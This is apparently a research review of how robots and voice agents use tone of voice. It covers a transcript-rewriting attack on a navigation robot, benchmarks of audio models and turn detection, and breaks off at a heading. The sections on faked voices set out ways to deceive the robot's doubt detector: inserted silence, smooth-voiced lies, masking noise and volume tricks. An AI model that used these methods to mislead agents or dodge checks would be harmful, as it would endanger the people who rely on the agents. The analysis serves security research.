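The attack rewrites the transcript between the speech recogniser and the language model, so a real attacker would need access to the robot's software. GPT-4 receives the transcript as a list of timed phrases, with instructions to remove words such as "probably", "maybe" and "should" and to add others such as "certainly" or "must". Each rewritten phrase keeps its original start and end times, and the note on loudness and pitch stays the same. The attack also makes GPT-4 copy the rewritten transcript as option A.

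Sun and colleagues print one set of directions before and after the attack. The speaker is explaining how to get from lab A to lab B: go straight, pass the locker room, and then "you will probably need to make a left turn". Before the attack, GPT-4 finds three reasons for doubt. One is the word "probably", another is the 7.4 seconds that the phrase takes, and the last is a large change in pitch at 23 seconds. It links the pitch change to the closing words, "and you will see lab B", which aren't even a direction. It then offers these options:

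- A: follow the directions in full
- B: pass the locker room, then ask someone
- C: turn right instead of left
- D: turn left, then ask someone
- E: ask someone straight away

After the attack, the doubtful phrase reads "And then you will make a left turn." GPT-4 cut "probably need to" and tidied some of the other phrases, but it did not add "certainly" here. The 7.4 seconds and the pitch change are still in the prompt, so the robot has lost one of its three reasons for doubt. A robot that received only the transcript would have no reason left. Sun and colleagues do not print the option the robot chose after the attack.

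The rewriting also strengthens one of the remaining clues. The original phrase has eleven words in 7.4 seconds, or about 1.5 words per second. The new one has eight in the same time, or 1.1 per second, so the speaker seems to hesitate more. At the start of the directions, the word "First" takes over two seconds. A careful attacker would adjust the timings as well, so this test is easier for the robot than a thorough attack on its text would be.

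### How much agreement the attack cost

The table shows how often each system chose the same option as the listener. The full system receives the transcript, GPT-4's reasoning and the vocal cues.

| System | Clips | Before | After | Loss in points | Share of matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | All | 22.16% | 9.78% | 12.4 | 56% |
| Transcript only | Doubt in the words | 21.75% | 7.91% | 13.8 | 64% |
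| Transcript only | Doubt only in the voice | 22.79% | 11.23% | 11.6 | 51% |
| Full system | All | 70.46% | 46.90% | 23.6 | 33% |
| Full system | Doubt in the words | 68.77% | 44.21% | 24.6 | 36% |
| Full system | Doubt only in the voice | 72.56% | 50.23% | 22.3 | 31% |

Sun and colleagues base their claim of robustness on the last column. The full system lost a third of its matches, while the transcript-only system lost more than half. But the full system lost almost twice as many points.

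The share of matches lost measures how heavily a system's good choices depended on the wording that the attacker changed. It works best for comparing systems that start at a similar level, and these two don't. The transcript-only system began barely above the 20% expected from random guessing, so it had few real successes to lose. The loss in points measures how many more instructions the robot handles differently from a person after the attack, which is about 118 of the 500 clips for the full system and 62 for the transcript-only one. Someone choosing between the two robots would care most about how they perform after the attack, when the full system still matches people's choices 47% of the time and the transcript-only system 10%.

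A more serious problem is that removing expressions of doubt probably didn't cause most of the damage. In 215 clips, the words contain no sign of doubt, so GPT-4 had no hedges to remove. The attack should have changed little for the transcript-only system on these clips, but the system lost half of its matches. The full system lost 22 points on these clips and 25 on the clips with doubtful wording. If the rewriting was otherwise equally disruptive for both groups, removing the expressions of doubt accounts for only about 2 points of the loss, which could easily be chance with a few hundred clips.

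Filling a transcript with "must" and "certainly" could make the model more trusting even where the original wording was neutral, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A robot that trusted everybody would choose A every time and would still match the listeners on the 66 clips (13.2%) where they also chose A. The attacked transcript-only system matched them less often than that.

The drop in agreement may come partly from the option letters. GPT-4 writes options B to D, and their order varies. Asking for help at the doubtful turn is option B in the cafeteria example from the last section but option D in another printed example. If GPT-4 wrote new options for the rewritten transcripts, the same letter may have stood for a different action than it did for the listener. The robot would then lose matches without having changed its plan. Rewriting the transcripts in neutral language,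 with every "probably" left in, would show how much agreement is lost for reasons unrelated to certainty.

The comparison also leaves out a system that uses GPT-4's reasoning on the transcript without any vocal cues. Adding the reasoning alone had already raised agreement from 22.16% to 49.30%. The attack results cover only a system with neither reasoning nor cues and a system with both, so they don't show whether the cues or the reasoning made the full system hold up better. If the system with reasoning alone had also kept two thirds of its matches under attack, the cues would not explain the difference.

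### The same percentages in TrustNavGPT

Sun and colleagues report identical figures for TrustNavGPT, with drops from 70.46% to 46.90% and from 22.16% to 9.78%. The two papers share a first author, a method of voice analysis and the 500 recordings, so this is one result published twice and gives no independent support. The later paper adds only a new name for the weaker system, LM-Nav with worked examples.

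The later paper also reports the attack's effect on navigation. After the attack, TrustNavGPT ended its runs an average of 0.91 metres from the target, up from 0.69, and the weaker system ended 2.72 metres away, up from 2.47. Sun and colleagues compare the increases in metres, 0.22 against 0.25, which slightly favours TrustNavGPT, their own system. In proportion, TrustNavGPT's distance grew by 32% and the other system's by 10%. For agreement with listeners, they compare proportional losses instead, which again favours TrustNavGPT, although the weaker system lost fewer points.

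The route efficiency score fell from 33.8% to 31.4% for TrustNavGPT and from 21.9% to 19.2% for the weaker system. The differences are small, and the simulation had few runs. The weaker system's distance and efficiency before the attack also equal the averages for TrustNavGPT without vocal cues, so its row of results seems to combine two systems.

Even so, TrustNavGPT lost 33% of its agreement with listeners but only 7% of its efficiency. Perhaps looking around made up for some of the poor choices. Picking the listener's letter may also matter less for reaching the target than the main test suggests.

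### The voice was honest throughout

In this attack, only the words are false, and the voice is still a reliable record of what the speaker felt. The result therefore supports only the claim that, by also measuring the voice, a robot can recover some of the doubt that has been removed from the text.

Speech recognisers also remove signs of doubt by accident, without an attacker. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran a larger version of Whisper on 150 calls in which the delivery or the speaker mattered, and its transcripts contained none of the added fillers or repetitions. These omissions resemble part of what GPT-4 did on purpose, so the test is also relevant, in part, to ordinary transcription errors.

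The test by Sun and colleagues is less convincing as a model of sabotage. Someone who can edit the transcript has little reason to tamper only with "probably" when they could change "left" to "right", which the vocal cues would not reveal. The test also doesn't cover the opposite case, an attacker who controls the voice but can't reach the software.

### What a faked voice might do

The cases below are inferences from the pseudocode and prompts that Sun and colleagues published. Nobody has reported running them.

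An attacker could try to fake hesitation by inserting silence into speech. In the cafeteria directions, the speaker says "you make a left turn" in 1.44 seconds, and nothing about it suggests doubt. If an attacker inserted five seconds of silence before "left", the phrase would last 6.44 seconds. In the printed examples, each phrase starts when the previous one ends, so silence always counts towards some phrase's length. The silence would also fill several of the one-second windows that the software compares, and the sudden drop from speech to silence would probably cross the loudness threshold.

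GPT-4 would then have a long phrase containing a large change in loudness. In the original clip, this combination made it doubt the right turn. Here it would probably falsely doubt the left turn, since the turn is correct and the speaker knew it.

An attack on the robot in Beyond Text would probably cause a short delay while the robot goes to the auditorium and asks a passer-by. The result would be worse if the passer-by were the attacker's accomplice and gave a wrong direction in a firm voice, or if the robot chose one of the alternative routes that GPT-4 makes up, such as turning right at the auditorium.

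An attack could do more harm to TrustNavGPT, because it might reject a correct instruction and turn right instead, following its own guess from the objects it sees. The attacker would not have to supply a false instruction.

An attacker may not need a recording. A rise in loudness counts as much as a drop, so someone nearby could make a loud noise while an honest speaker says "turn left". The robot would then receive a note that the loudness changed sharply during that phrase. A single clap might be too short, because the software averages loudness over a whole second, but a shout or a dragged chair could be enough. In a busy building, background noise will sometimes have the same effect without an attacker.

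A liar could make the robot trust a wrong direction by saying it at an even pace and volume. The note would then read "No Change" for both loudness and pitch, and no phrase would be much longer than the others. The speaker would need little control over pitch, because the threshold is so high. A rehearsed speaker or ordinary text-to-speech software could do this. Someone who is honestly mistaken but confident would have the same effect.

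If the robot accepts the speaker's directions, it chooses option A and goes the wrong way. TrustNavGPT's cameras would be little help, because it checks directions against its surroundings only where it has already judged the speaker unsure. A smooth voice would therefore avoid both the check on the speaker and the check on the surroundings.

The robot might still reject what the speaker says, though, because the full system chose A for only 15 of the 500 test clips, none of which has a confident speaker. A robot that hardly ever accepted instructions given in a confident voice would resist liars well, but it would reject honest people who know the way almost as often.

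The published measure of success would also miss this attack, because it counts how often the robot agrees with people who heard the same voice. If a liar sounds sure enough to convince both the listeners and the robot, they all make the same wrong choice, and the robot's answer counts as a success. To test for false trust, experimenters need to use directions they know to be right or wrong and score the robot on where it ends up.

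A bigger change elsewhere can mask a real sign of doubt, because the note gives at most one change in loudness and one in pitch. For example, a speaker's voice might drop noticeably as they describe a turn they are wrong about. If a door slams during another phrase, the note gives the time of the slam and leaves out the drop.

An attacker would want the slam to come after the wrong turn, because the robot then makes the turn without question and stops for help further on, in the wrong corridor. If the slam comes before the wrong turn, the robot asks for help before turning, and a passer-by who knows the building may correct the whole route.

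Masking would be less reliable than a smooth lie, because the note still lists the length of every phrase. With duration as its only vocal cue, the system matched listeners 60.88% of the time, not far below the 70.46% with all three cues. But the other cues were absent in that test. After masking, they would be present and point to the wrong phrase, which could do more harm than leaving them out. An attacker who could edit the recording could also stretch a harmless phrase to draw attention away from the long one.

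Two more features of the design could hide hesitation. First, the software ignores loudness and pitch in the first and last three seconds, which make up between a fifth and three fifths of a 10 to 30 second clip. It would check a false direction at the very end only for duration. Second, the loudness threshold is a fixed amount, so halving a recording's volume would reduce a change of 0.05, which counts, to 0.025, which doesn't. Sun and colleagues scaled their recordings to a common peak level, and a robot that did the same would reverse the drop in volume. However, one loud bang would then set the peak and make the speech around it quieter.

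All of these attacks have to succeed at several stages to have a physical effect. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, lists three: the model has to accept the harmful instruction, the planning software has to turn it into a suitable plan, and the machine has to be able to carry the plan out. According to the survey, counting every instruction the model fails to refuse as a successful physical attack exaggerates the risk.

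In Beyond Text, a faked change in voice works only if it crosses a threshold, GPT-4 connects it with the phrase the attacker intended, and GPT-3.5 prefers the option the attacker wants. The software compares whole seconds of sound, so a fake near the boundary between two phrases could make the wrong one seem doubtful. Faked confidence has to pass the fewest stages, because the software only has to find nothing unusual.

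### The nearest experiments since then

No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have faked vocal cues to mislead an agent that acts on them. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses panicked and commanding voices as an attack, but it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Other recent experiments cover some of the steps between a faked voice and a wrong action.

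*RIPA* (2026) tests a spoken attack on robots that run on ROS 2, a common software framework for robotics, and use a language model to control their movements. A synthetic voice speaks a malicious command, Whisper transcribes it, and the model's decision becomes a command to the motors. The experiment used the same transcript in every run to keep recognition errors out of the results, so tone could not affect the outcome.

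Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, kept a caller's opening words the same and changed the delivery. In one scenario, a bank's voice agent must either approve an $8,400 transfer or pass it to staff. The caller sounds either calm or frightened, and fear could mean that somebody is forcing them. Four commercial systems approved the transfer in all 20 runs with the calm caller and in 19 of 20 with the frightened one. When prompted to consider how the caller sounded and not to rely on the words alone, they passed the frightened caller's transfer to staff in 15 of 20 runs and still approved the calm caller's in 16.

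Bartelds and colleagues treat the fear as real, but a speech synthesiser produced it. Someone who wanted to block another person's legitimate payment could use the same software. The fake would almost never have worked with the ordinary prompt, but it would have worked about three times in four with the prompt that protects frightened customers. There were only five runs per system, but the results show why it is hard to make an agent more responsive to real distress without also making it more responsive to acted distress.

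Mangla tested the same thing on a much larger scale with a benchmark called VoxParity. In each of its 183 scenarios, the words stay the same but the audio changes, which changes the correct tool call (the structured command that an agent sends to other software). Nearly all the voices are synthetic. In one scenario, a traveller asks to change a booking and says "It's for a family matter". If the caller sounds bereaved, the agent should offer the airline's bereavement options. The four leading systems all recognised the grief, and none went ahead with a standard change. The words may have helped them recognise it, but a traveller could still benefit by faking grief.

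The effect was weaker across the whole benchmark. Of the 23 systems that could also work from a transcript, 11 responded to the sound more than a comparison system that never heard it. When the audio called for protection, these 23 systems were 12 points less likely to carry out the routine request if they heard the caller than if they read the same words. A faked emotion would therefore have made no difference most of the time. The systems hardest to fool this way would also ignore a caller in real trouble.

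One of Mangla's further tests is closer to the design of Beyond Text. A language model that received only text scored 0.34 out of 1 on the calls where the sound mattered. When the prompt included an accurate transcript and a one-sentence description of how the caller sounded, it scored 0.76, higher than any system that worked from the audio without help. In a similar test on another model, a sham description made no difference, so the content of the description seems to have mattered. The real descriptions were always true, because they came from the instructions used to generate the voices, so the test doesn't show what a false one would do. But a model that receives only text can't check the description against the sound, so an attacker who could alter the description might have more influence over the agent than one who faked the voice.

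## Do models that hear the sound directly act on tone of voice?

Audio language models mostly don't act on tone of voice unless somebody has trained or instructed them to. They receive the sound directly, so a faked hesitation can reach them without crossing thresholds like those in Beyond Text. But many of these models can recognise how a speaker sounds when asked, and still choose the action they would have chosen from the words alone. This makes them hard to influence through tone of voice, but they also miss real warnings that it conveys.

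### Unspoken needs and a hesitant "That could work"

In *Hear2Act*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) traced this gap from tone of voice to the final choice. Their benchmark has 480 scenarios, ten for each of 48 consumer services such as budget flights, mortgages and dog training. A simulated user asks an assistant for help choosing something but leaves three needs unspoken: a firm requirement, a strong preference and a milder one. Someone who asks for a cheap flight may also need it to be nonstop, strongly prefer a short journey and mildly prefer to fly by day.

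The assistant chooses from 11 options. Eight cover every combination of meeting or missing the user's three unspoken needs. Another meets all three needs but is worse in some other way, and the last two break the original request. Only one option counts as the best fit, so a random choice would succeed 9% of the time. The conversation starts from an option that looks attractive but conflicts with the unspoken needs. On each of up to 20 turns, the assistant can ask a question, recommend an option or confirm the current one. The user's side of the conversation follows fixed rules, and no single question brings out all three needs.

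Each scenario has two matched versions. Suppose the assistant has suggested a night flight. In one version the user answers, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other the user says only "That could work...", and a speech synthesiser makes it sound hesitant. An assistant that goes by the words alone will confirm the night flight and fail. If a suggestion misses a firm requirement, the user always says so in words, so tone matters only for the two preferences.

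The hesitation shows only that something is unsettled. The assistant still has to ask the right question to learn what the user wants, and then find the right option. A model could recognise the tone perfectly and still fail at either step.

### The gap between hearing and acting

Liu and colleagues tested two audio language models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Omni and the older Qwen2-Audio. In a separate listening test, Qwen2.5-Omni heard 100 synthetic replies and judged whether the user in each was satisfied with the current option. It was right 85% of the time, while two human listeners averaged 92%. The next table shows how often each model found the best option when only the user's voice hinted at their preferences.

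| What the assistant received | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.8% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Sound | 16.9% | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Sound and transcript | 15.4% | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Transcript and an emotion label from separate software | 35.2% | 29.7% | 32.5% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the voice | 42.5% | 36.7% | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the user's true state | 44.0% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

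Adding the sound to the transcript raised average success by less than one point, while adding a written judgment of what the sound conveyed raised it by 25 points. To write this judgment, the model listened to the reply and stated in one sentence whether the user seemed satisfied. The same model then chose its next action from the transcript and that sentence, without the sound. It did almost as well as when it was told whether the user was actually satisfied, so most of the failure in the ordinary set-up came in acting on the tone, after the model had heard it.

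Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Asking a model whether the user is satisfied hints that the user may not be, and nobody tested the same question with the transcript alone, so some of the 25 points may come from the question. The sound still seems to have contributed, because the emotion label raised success to 32.5% even though the software that produced the label was never asked about the recommendation.

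In this test, tone helped only when the user's words left something out. When the user stated every need aloud, the two models averaged 52.3% success with the transcript alone and 49.8% with the sound as well. Even a correct label lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's success rate from 55.8% to 49.2%.

### What a false label does to the decision

Five text models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, took the same test without hearing the voice. Correct labels marking the user's reaction as resolved or unresolved raised their average success from 26.9% to 63.7% when only the voice hinted at the user's preferences, and from 66.4% to 72.7% when the user stated them. In the hinted version, the labels led the models to ask more than twice as many questions, and the share of conversations in which they settled on a wrong option fell from 69.7% to 26.7%.

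One printed example is less convincing than these averages. A user wants a security system for an Airbnb, and Kimi K2.5, working from the transcript alone, takes "Okay, sounds good" as agreement to a system that misses one of the user's preferences. With labels, it finds the best option. But the label that changed what the model did was on a turn where the user had already objected in words, and the flat "Okay" never came up in the labelled conversation. The example therefore shows a label prompting one more question, and the evidence that labels expose hidden doubt comes from the averages.

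The researchers then gave the text models false labels on 48 of the scenarios. These are the pooled results for the version in which only the voice hints at the preferences.

| Label at each turn | Success | The voice it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | The model gets no information about the voice |
| Always "resolved" | 35.4% | A user who always sounds satisfied |
| Correct labels shuffled between turns | 42.5% | A user who sounds satisfied or doubtful at the wrong moments |
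| Always "unresolved" | 53.3% | A user who always sounds doubtful |
| Correct | 68.1% | An honest voice |

This is the closest published measurement of how a faked cue affects a decision. If a faked voice caused the part of a cue-reading agent that describes the speaker to mislabel them, the language model would receive this kind of false label. The scenarios and the rules for the user's replies stay the same across the five conditions, so the differences in success come from the label. The attack on Beyond Text instead falsified the words and left the vocal cues true.

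Faked satisfaction, which should produce false trust, lowered the models' scores by 33 points compared with correct labels. The models still did about as well as they did with no label, with a difference of 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.4 to 5.4). In this task, an attacker who always sounded satisfied could remove the benefit of reading the voice but do little more damage.

That limit may not hold when the words are clear. In the version where users stated their needs, labelling every turn "resolved" lowered success by 5 points compared with no label. The interval runs from −11.0 to 0.2, so the drop could be chance. But it may mean that a false label sometimes outweighs what a user has plainly said. The test has only 48 scenarios, too few to settle this.

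Faked doubt did less harm. Scores with constant "unresolved" labels were 15 points lower than with correct labels, but more than 18 points higher than with no label. The assistant starts with an unsuitable option, so doubt is usually right at first, and the scoring doesn't penalize extra questions. The same false label would do more harm if it made a robot abandon a correct route.

Beyond Text did not test whether any note on the voice would have made the model more suspicious, whatever the note contained. Liu and colleagues ran such a control, though in a different task. Correct labels added 33 points and shuffled labels added less than 8, so the content did matter. However, constant suspicion alone would have added more than half of the 33 points, and the rest depended on having the right label at the right moment.

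In the false-label test, a program supplied the false labels, and nobody tried to produce them with a voice. The listening test partly fills this gap. Its replies were synthetic, and Qwen2.5-Omni still labelled 86% of the satisfied clips and 84% of the unsatisfied ones as the synthesiser intended. With another synthesiser, the model recognised only 64% of the unsatisfied clips, although people recognised 93%, so a fake that convinces people may fail on a model. These figures suggest that ordinary speech software could often produce a false label, but the two tests used different models, and nobody has tested the two steps together.

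### Where the tone gets lost

In Hear2Act, the voice supplied information that the words left out. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) made the words contradict the voice. Their benchmark, VoxParadox, has 2,000 synthetic clips covering ten properties of speech, including age, emotion, pitch, volume, speed and intonation. For example, a speaker with falling intonation might claim to be speaking with a rising tone. A multiple-choice question then asks about the sound, and the choices include both the true answer and the false one stated in the clip.

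Across 12 models, an average of 15.3% of answers matched the sound and 64.3% matched the words. Most questions have four choices, so a model that guessed at random would match the sound about a quarter of the time. These models did worse because they tended to choose the wrong answer that matched the words. GPT-4o Audio matched the sound 8.6% of the time and the words 81.6% of the time.

Pang and colleagues then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps properties such as pitch and volume. Without intelligible words to follow, Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, could use some of the sound. It improved from 17.4% to 38.8%, and its agreement with the words fell from 68.5% to 28.9%.

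To find out where the rest went, the researchers looked inside Audio Flamingo 3. A model processes sound in a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's numbers. At every second layer, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from that layer's numbers. If the probe succeeds, that layer still contains the information.

The probes detected pitch, volume and speed more accurately in the early or middle layers of the sound encoder than in its last layer, which normally feeds the language model. Accuracy often dropped again where the encoder's output enters the language model. A likely reason is that developers first train such encoders to recognise words, and a word stays the same whether the speaker says it high or low.

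The other problem was that much of the information reached the language model but had no effect on its output. Probes on the model's layers did far better than its own answers. For recognising speakers, the probes improved in deeper layers while the model's answers stayed poor. The researchers trained each probe for a single question, which gave it an advantage, but the gap was large across the tasks.

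Emotion follows a similar pattern. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) introduced LISTEN, a test that separates emotion in the words from emotion in the voice. As Bartelds and colleagues summarise it, models labelled speech neutral when the words carried no emotion, even if the voice did. When words and voice conflicted, as in sarcasm, the models detected the conflict but couldn't identify the emotion.

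Nearly all of these clips come from actors or synthesisers. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people, some made while the speaker had a hand in near-freezing water. The speakers read sentences unrelated to pain and also rated their pain aloud. Seven models, including gpt-realtime and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to judge whether the speaker was in pain. They scored between 48% and 50% on the neutral sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and between 89% and almost 100% on the spoken ratings.

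The vocal signs of pain were faint in these recordings. Software trained on 88 measurements of the voice reached only 66%. But a probe on an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni reached 74%, and the signal weakened in later layers, much as in VoxParadox. Gemini 3.1 Pro always identified which of two altered clips had the higher pitch, so it could detect at least one relevant cue but did not use it to identify pain.

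Li and colleagues also measured the cues and wrote them into the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two clips by the same speaker showed more pain. Adding the measurements to the sound raised its score from 52% to 82%, but with the measurements alone it scored 89%. So even for a model that can hear, the sound would be a poor safeguard against a false description.

The systems Bartelds and colleagues tested were much better at recognising distress in synthesised speech. The comparison is loose because the emotions, the models and the strength of the cues all differ. Still, it raises the possibility that a model responds to distress that is clearly performed but misses real distress.

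### Training a model to respond to tone

Changes to a model's design and training can narrow the gap. Pang and colleagues added a component that combines several layers of the encoder, weighting each according to the question. They then trained the model on pairs of right and wrong answers to favor the one supported by the sound. Audio Flamingo 3's score on VoxParadox rose from 17.4% to 65.2%, and Qwen2-Audio's rose from 14.9% to 72.3%, although neither had been trained on VoxParadox itself.

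Intonation improved much less than most of the other properties. Qwen2-Audio reached 100% on comparing pitch between clips but only 27.5%, about chance, on identifying how pitch moves within a sentence. People rely on that movement as one of the main cues to how certain a speaker is. A model can therefore learn to judge how high a voice is very well and still be poor at detecting doubt.

A reminder can sometimes bring out part of a model's ability to act on how a speaker sounds. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on spoken requests in which the voice should change the reply. For example, a child who asks how to use a kitchen knife should get a more careful answer than an adult. The model took the voice or background sounds into account in 14.6% of its replies. A short instruction to attend to how the speaker sounds raised that to 29.0%.

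Reminders lose force in long conversations and compete with other instructions, so the team trained the behaviour into the model. The model answers a spoken request without the reminder. For each token of that answer, the training compares two sets of probabilities for the next token: p, without the reminder, and q, from the same model with it. The distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses the KL divergence from Beyond Text and the average m = (p + q) / 2:

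JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Careful" 10% of the time without the reminder, but uses each word 50% of the time with it. The average is 70% "Sure" and 30% "Careful", and the divergence is about 0.10. Training reduces this divergence across the whole answer, so that the model without the reminder behaves more like the model with it.

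After this training, 40.3% of replies took the sound into account, more than with the reminder alone. The training requests covered children's voices and children in the background, and none were chosen for emotion, but the share of replies that suited the speaker's emotion still rose from zero to 55.6%. This spillover has a drawback for security, because training a model to adjust its replies to one kind of voice can make it adjust to others, including some that the developers have not tested for abuse.

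Wang and colleagues graded the content of a model's replies, while Nie and colleagues scored a robot's actions in their simulated "Yes!" or "Yes?" task. Their HEAR system succeeded in 89 of 100 trials, against 70 for a robot that worked from a transcript. But access to the sound was clearly not enough, since two smaller robot models that also took in raw sound succeeded in only 38 and 31 trials, fewer than the 48 for a model with no sound at all.

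HEAR is built on Qwen3-Omni, the same family of models that got none of the intonation questions right in VoxParadox. The tests differ, because the words in VoxParadox point to a wrong answer, while the "yes" in HEAR's test doesn't indicate either bottle. HEAR also has a separate memory for sound and was trained on demonstrations of its tasks. But the difference in results suggests that an audio model's failure to pick up on intonation is due in good part to its training, and that developers can correct it for a particular action.

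### The voice systems of late 2026

Most of the models above are small or at least a year old, so they are a poor guide to current products. Bartelds and colleagues tested four commercial systems in mid-2026, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Besides the bank transfer from the last section, they simulated an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call. The caller cried throughout but insisted that everything was fine. Each of the four systems ended the call in all five of its runs, as it did when the caller was calm. In another scenario, the systems signed up every volunteer who agreed in a mocking voice.

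Three of the four models could hear the difference in tone. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, for example, recognised distress, fear and sarcasm in all 20 attempts at each and never reported them in the matching calm or sincere clips, but it still ended the calls with crying people. Explicitly instructing the systems not to end the call on the words alone changed the outcome in 1 of 20 runs, although they mentioned the caller's distress more often.

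With a vaguer instruction to pay close attention to how the customer sounds, GPT Realtime 2 referred the transfer in the bank scenario to staff in three of five runs with the frightened caller and three of five with the calm one. The instruction seems to have made the model more likely to refer the transfer without making it better at telling the voices apart, though five runs with each caller are too few to be sure.

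Mangla ran the larger VoxParity benchmark in September 2026 and designed it to separate real listening from general caution. Each system handles a call from the audio and then from an exact transcript. The same happens with a comparison pipeline whose language model only ever reads text. The measure is a difference between differences:

Gain = (score with audio − score with transcript) for the system − the same difference for the pipeline

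A system that is cautious with everybody shows no gain, because its caution raises both of its scores. Of the seven commercial real-time agents that could take this test, only Gemini 2.5 Live, an older one, had a gain clearly above zero. Gemini 3.8 Live and gpt-realtime-2.1 scored above the pipeline on calls with an audible cue, but the test couldn't show that the sound caused that lead. Newer versions did not reliably respond more to the voice than older ones.

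Mangla estimates that recognising the cues perfectly would add only 0.04 to the four leading systems' score out of 1, while deciding perfectly how to act on the cues they recognise would add 0.28. In one scenario, a hotel guest asks in a frightened whisper for bags to be taken to the lobby. All four systems recognised the fear, but only one alerted security.

The four leading systems gained 0.33 on emotional calls when the agent's instructions included a rule for such cases, and had no measurable gain without one. A written rule gives an honest caller in trouble a better chance, but it also lets a caller who knows the rule trigger it.

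The kind of emotion mattered too. The four leading systems followed the words anyway in only 6% of cases after recognising panic, gasping, grief or similar alarm, but in 52% after recognising quieter states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm. Mangla chose this grouping after seeing the data, so the pattern needs another test. Hesitation is closer to the quiet group. If the pattern holds, sounding panicked would influence a current voice agent more than sounding unsure, and the agent will often ignore a speaker's quiet uncertainty.

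### What a model gains and loses by ignoring tone

Responding well to tone also makes the robot with the two bottles easier to mislead. If somebody played a recording of a questioning "Yes?" while HEAR held the correct bottle, the robot should switch bottles about as reliably as it does for an honest speaker. Nobody has run this as an attack, but for such a task the robot's success rate of about 89% is a fair estimate of how often the attack would work. A robot that ignored tone would resist the recording, but it would pick the wrong bottle about half the time even without an attack.

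Most voice agents miss more calls that need protection than people do, but overreact to fewer ordinary ones. In VoxParity, the 28 systems carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls that needed protection and overreacted on 12% of ordinary calls. About 20 volunteers who played the same scenarios as a game carried out the request on 18% of the calls that needed protection and overreacted on 21% of ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the volunteers knew that the caller's voice mattered and didn't see the written rules. Almost all the voices were synthetic, so nearly every protective response was to simulated cues. A caller faking distress would probably have drawn a protective response from the volunteers more often than from the systems.

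Developers can also leave out tone by using a transcript, and in ordinary conversation they may lose little by doing so. *InteractionBench* (2026) checked whether systems kept track of long conversations, for instance by rejecting a false claim about what they had said earlier. A pipeline of separate components passed 39 of 52 checks, while GPT-Realtime passed 35, GPT-Live 44 and Gemini Live 46. These checks don't depend on how the user sounds, and the results suggest that a system can follow a conversation about as well without acting on sound directly. On an emergency line, using only a transcript would protect the dispatcher from faked panic, but the crying caller could be understood only by saying what is wrong.

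## Do pauses, fillers and self-corrections make voice agents take the wrong action?

Yes, and self-corrections do more damage than pauses or fillers. A pause can make an agent misjudge when the speaker has finished, and after a self-correction the agent may keep the detail that the speaker has just replaced ("Tuesday, no, Wednesday"). Both errors can happen even if the agent ignores tone of voice and doesn't take hesitation as a sign of doubt.

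*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an agent's interpretation of speech starts to have consequences. The agent can change its interpretation freely until it crosses this boundary, which can happen while the person is still talking. After that, the interpretation is part of a plan, a stored record or a command to other software, and changing it may require the agent to undo something.

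### How an agent decides that the speaker has finished

The simplest method is a timer. Software labels each moment of sound as speech or silence, and the timer starts when speech stops and resets if it resumes. If the silence reaches a set limit, the agent treats the turn as over and responds to what it has heard so far. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* gives example settings with a limit of 500 milliseconds. Those settings also include a loudness threshold, so the software may label someone whose voice trails off as silent while they are still speaking.

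Half a second of silence can mean that a speaker has finished or is trying to remember a name. *JEV-VAD* (2026) distinguishes timing, which shows how long the speaker has paused, from the words before the pause, which help show whether the thought is complete. Newer detectors therefore estimate the probability that the speaker is done and adjust how long they wait. If a sentence trails off in "uhhm", OpenAI's detector gives a low probability that the speaker is done and waits longer.

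LiveKit, a company that makes software for building voice agents, offers a detector that uses intonation, pitch, rhythm and the agent's last message to judge whether a speaker has finished. The last message matters because "seven" is a full answer to "How many guests?" but only the start of a phone number. Without the detector, an agent built with LiveKit waits between 0.5 and 3 seconds by default before replying. With it, the range is 0.3 to 2.5 seconds, so the agent replies sooner when the speaker sounds finished but also interrupts sooner when the detector is wrong. The upper limit applies however unfinished the sentence sounds, so someone who needs four seconds to find a word will lose their turn.

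LiveKit's older, transcript-based detector recognises 99.3% of finished turns in English and 87% of the pauses after which the speaker continues. If its errors were independent, it would mistake at least one pause for the end of the turn in 43% of turns with four pauses. Text alone seems to be a poor indicator of when a turn has ended. In *Less can be More* (2026), a text-only detector triggered too early more than five times per utterance on average. Adding prosody improved detection in every combination of inputs, although a prosody-only detector also gave many false alarms.

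Tone of voice can therefore affect even an agent that receives only a transcript. The language model never receives the pitch, but the detector uses it to decide where the transcript ends. The detector may end a speaker's turn sooner if their pitch falls before a pause than if it stays up. This follows from the design, but none of these sources measures how often it leads to a wrong action.

Full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, often determine when to talk without a separate detector. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports that its model started talking at 17% of pauses in a synthetic test, against 58% for the next-best open system. Training a model to use tools may make it interrupt more pauses. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, describe a system that took over at 68.2% of pauses after training on tool calls, compared with 53.2% without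 that training.

### From a pause to a payment

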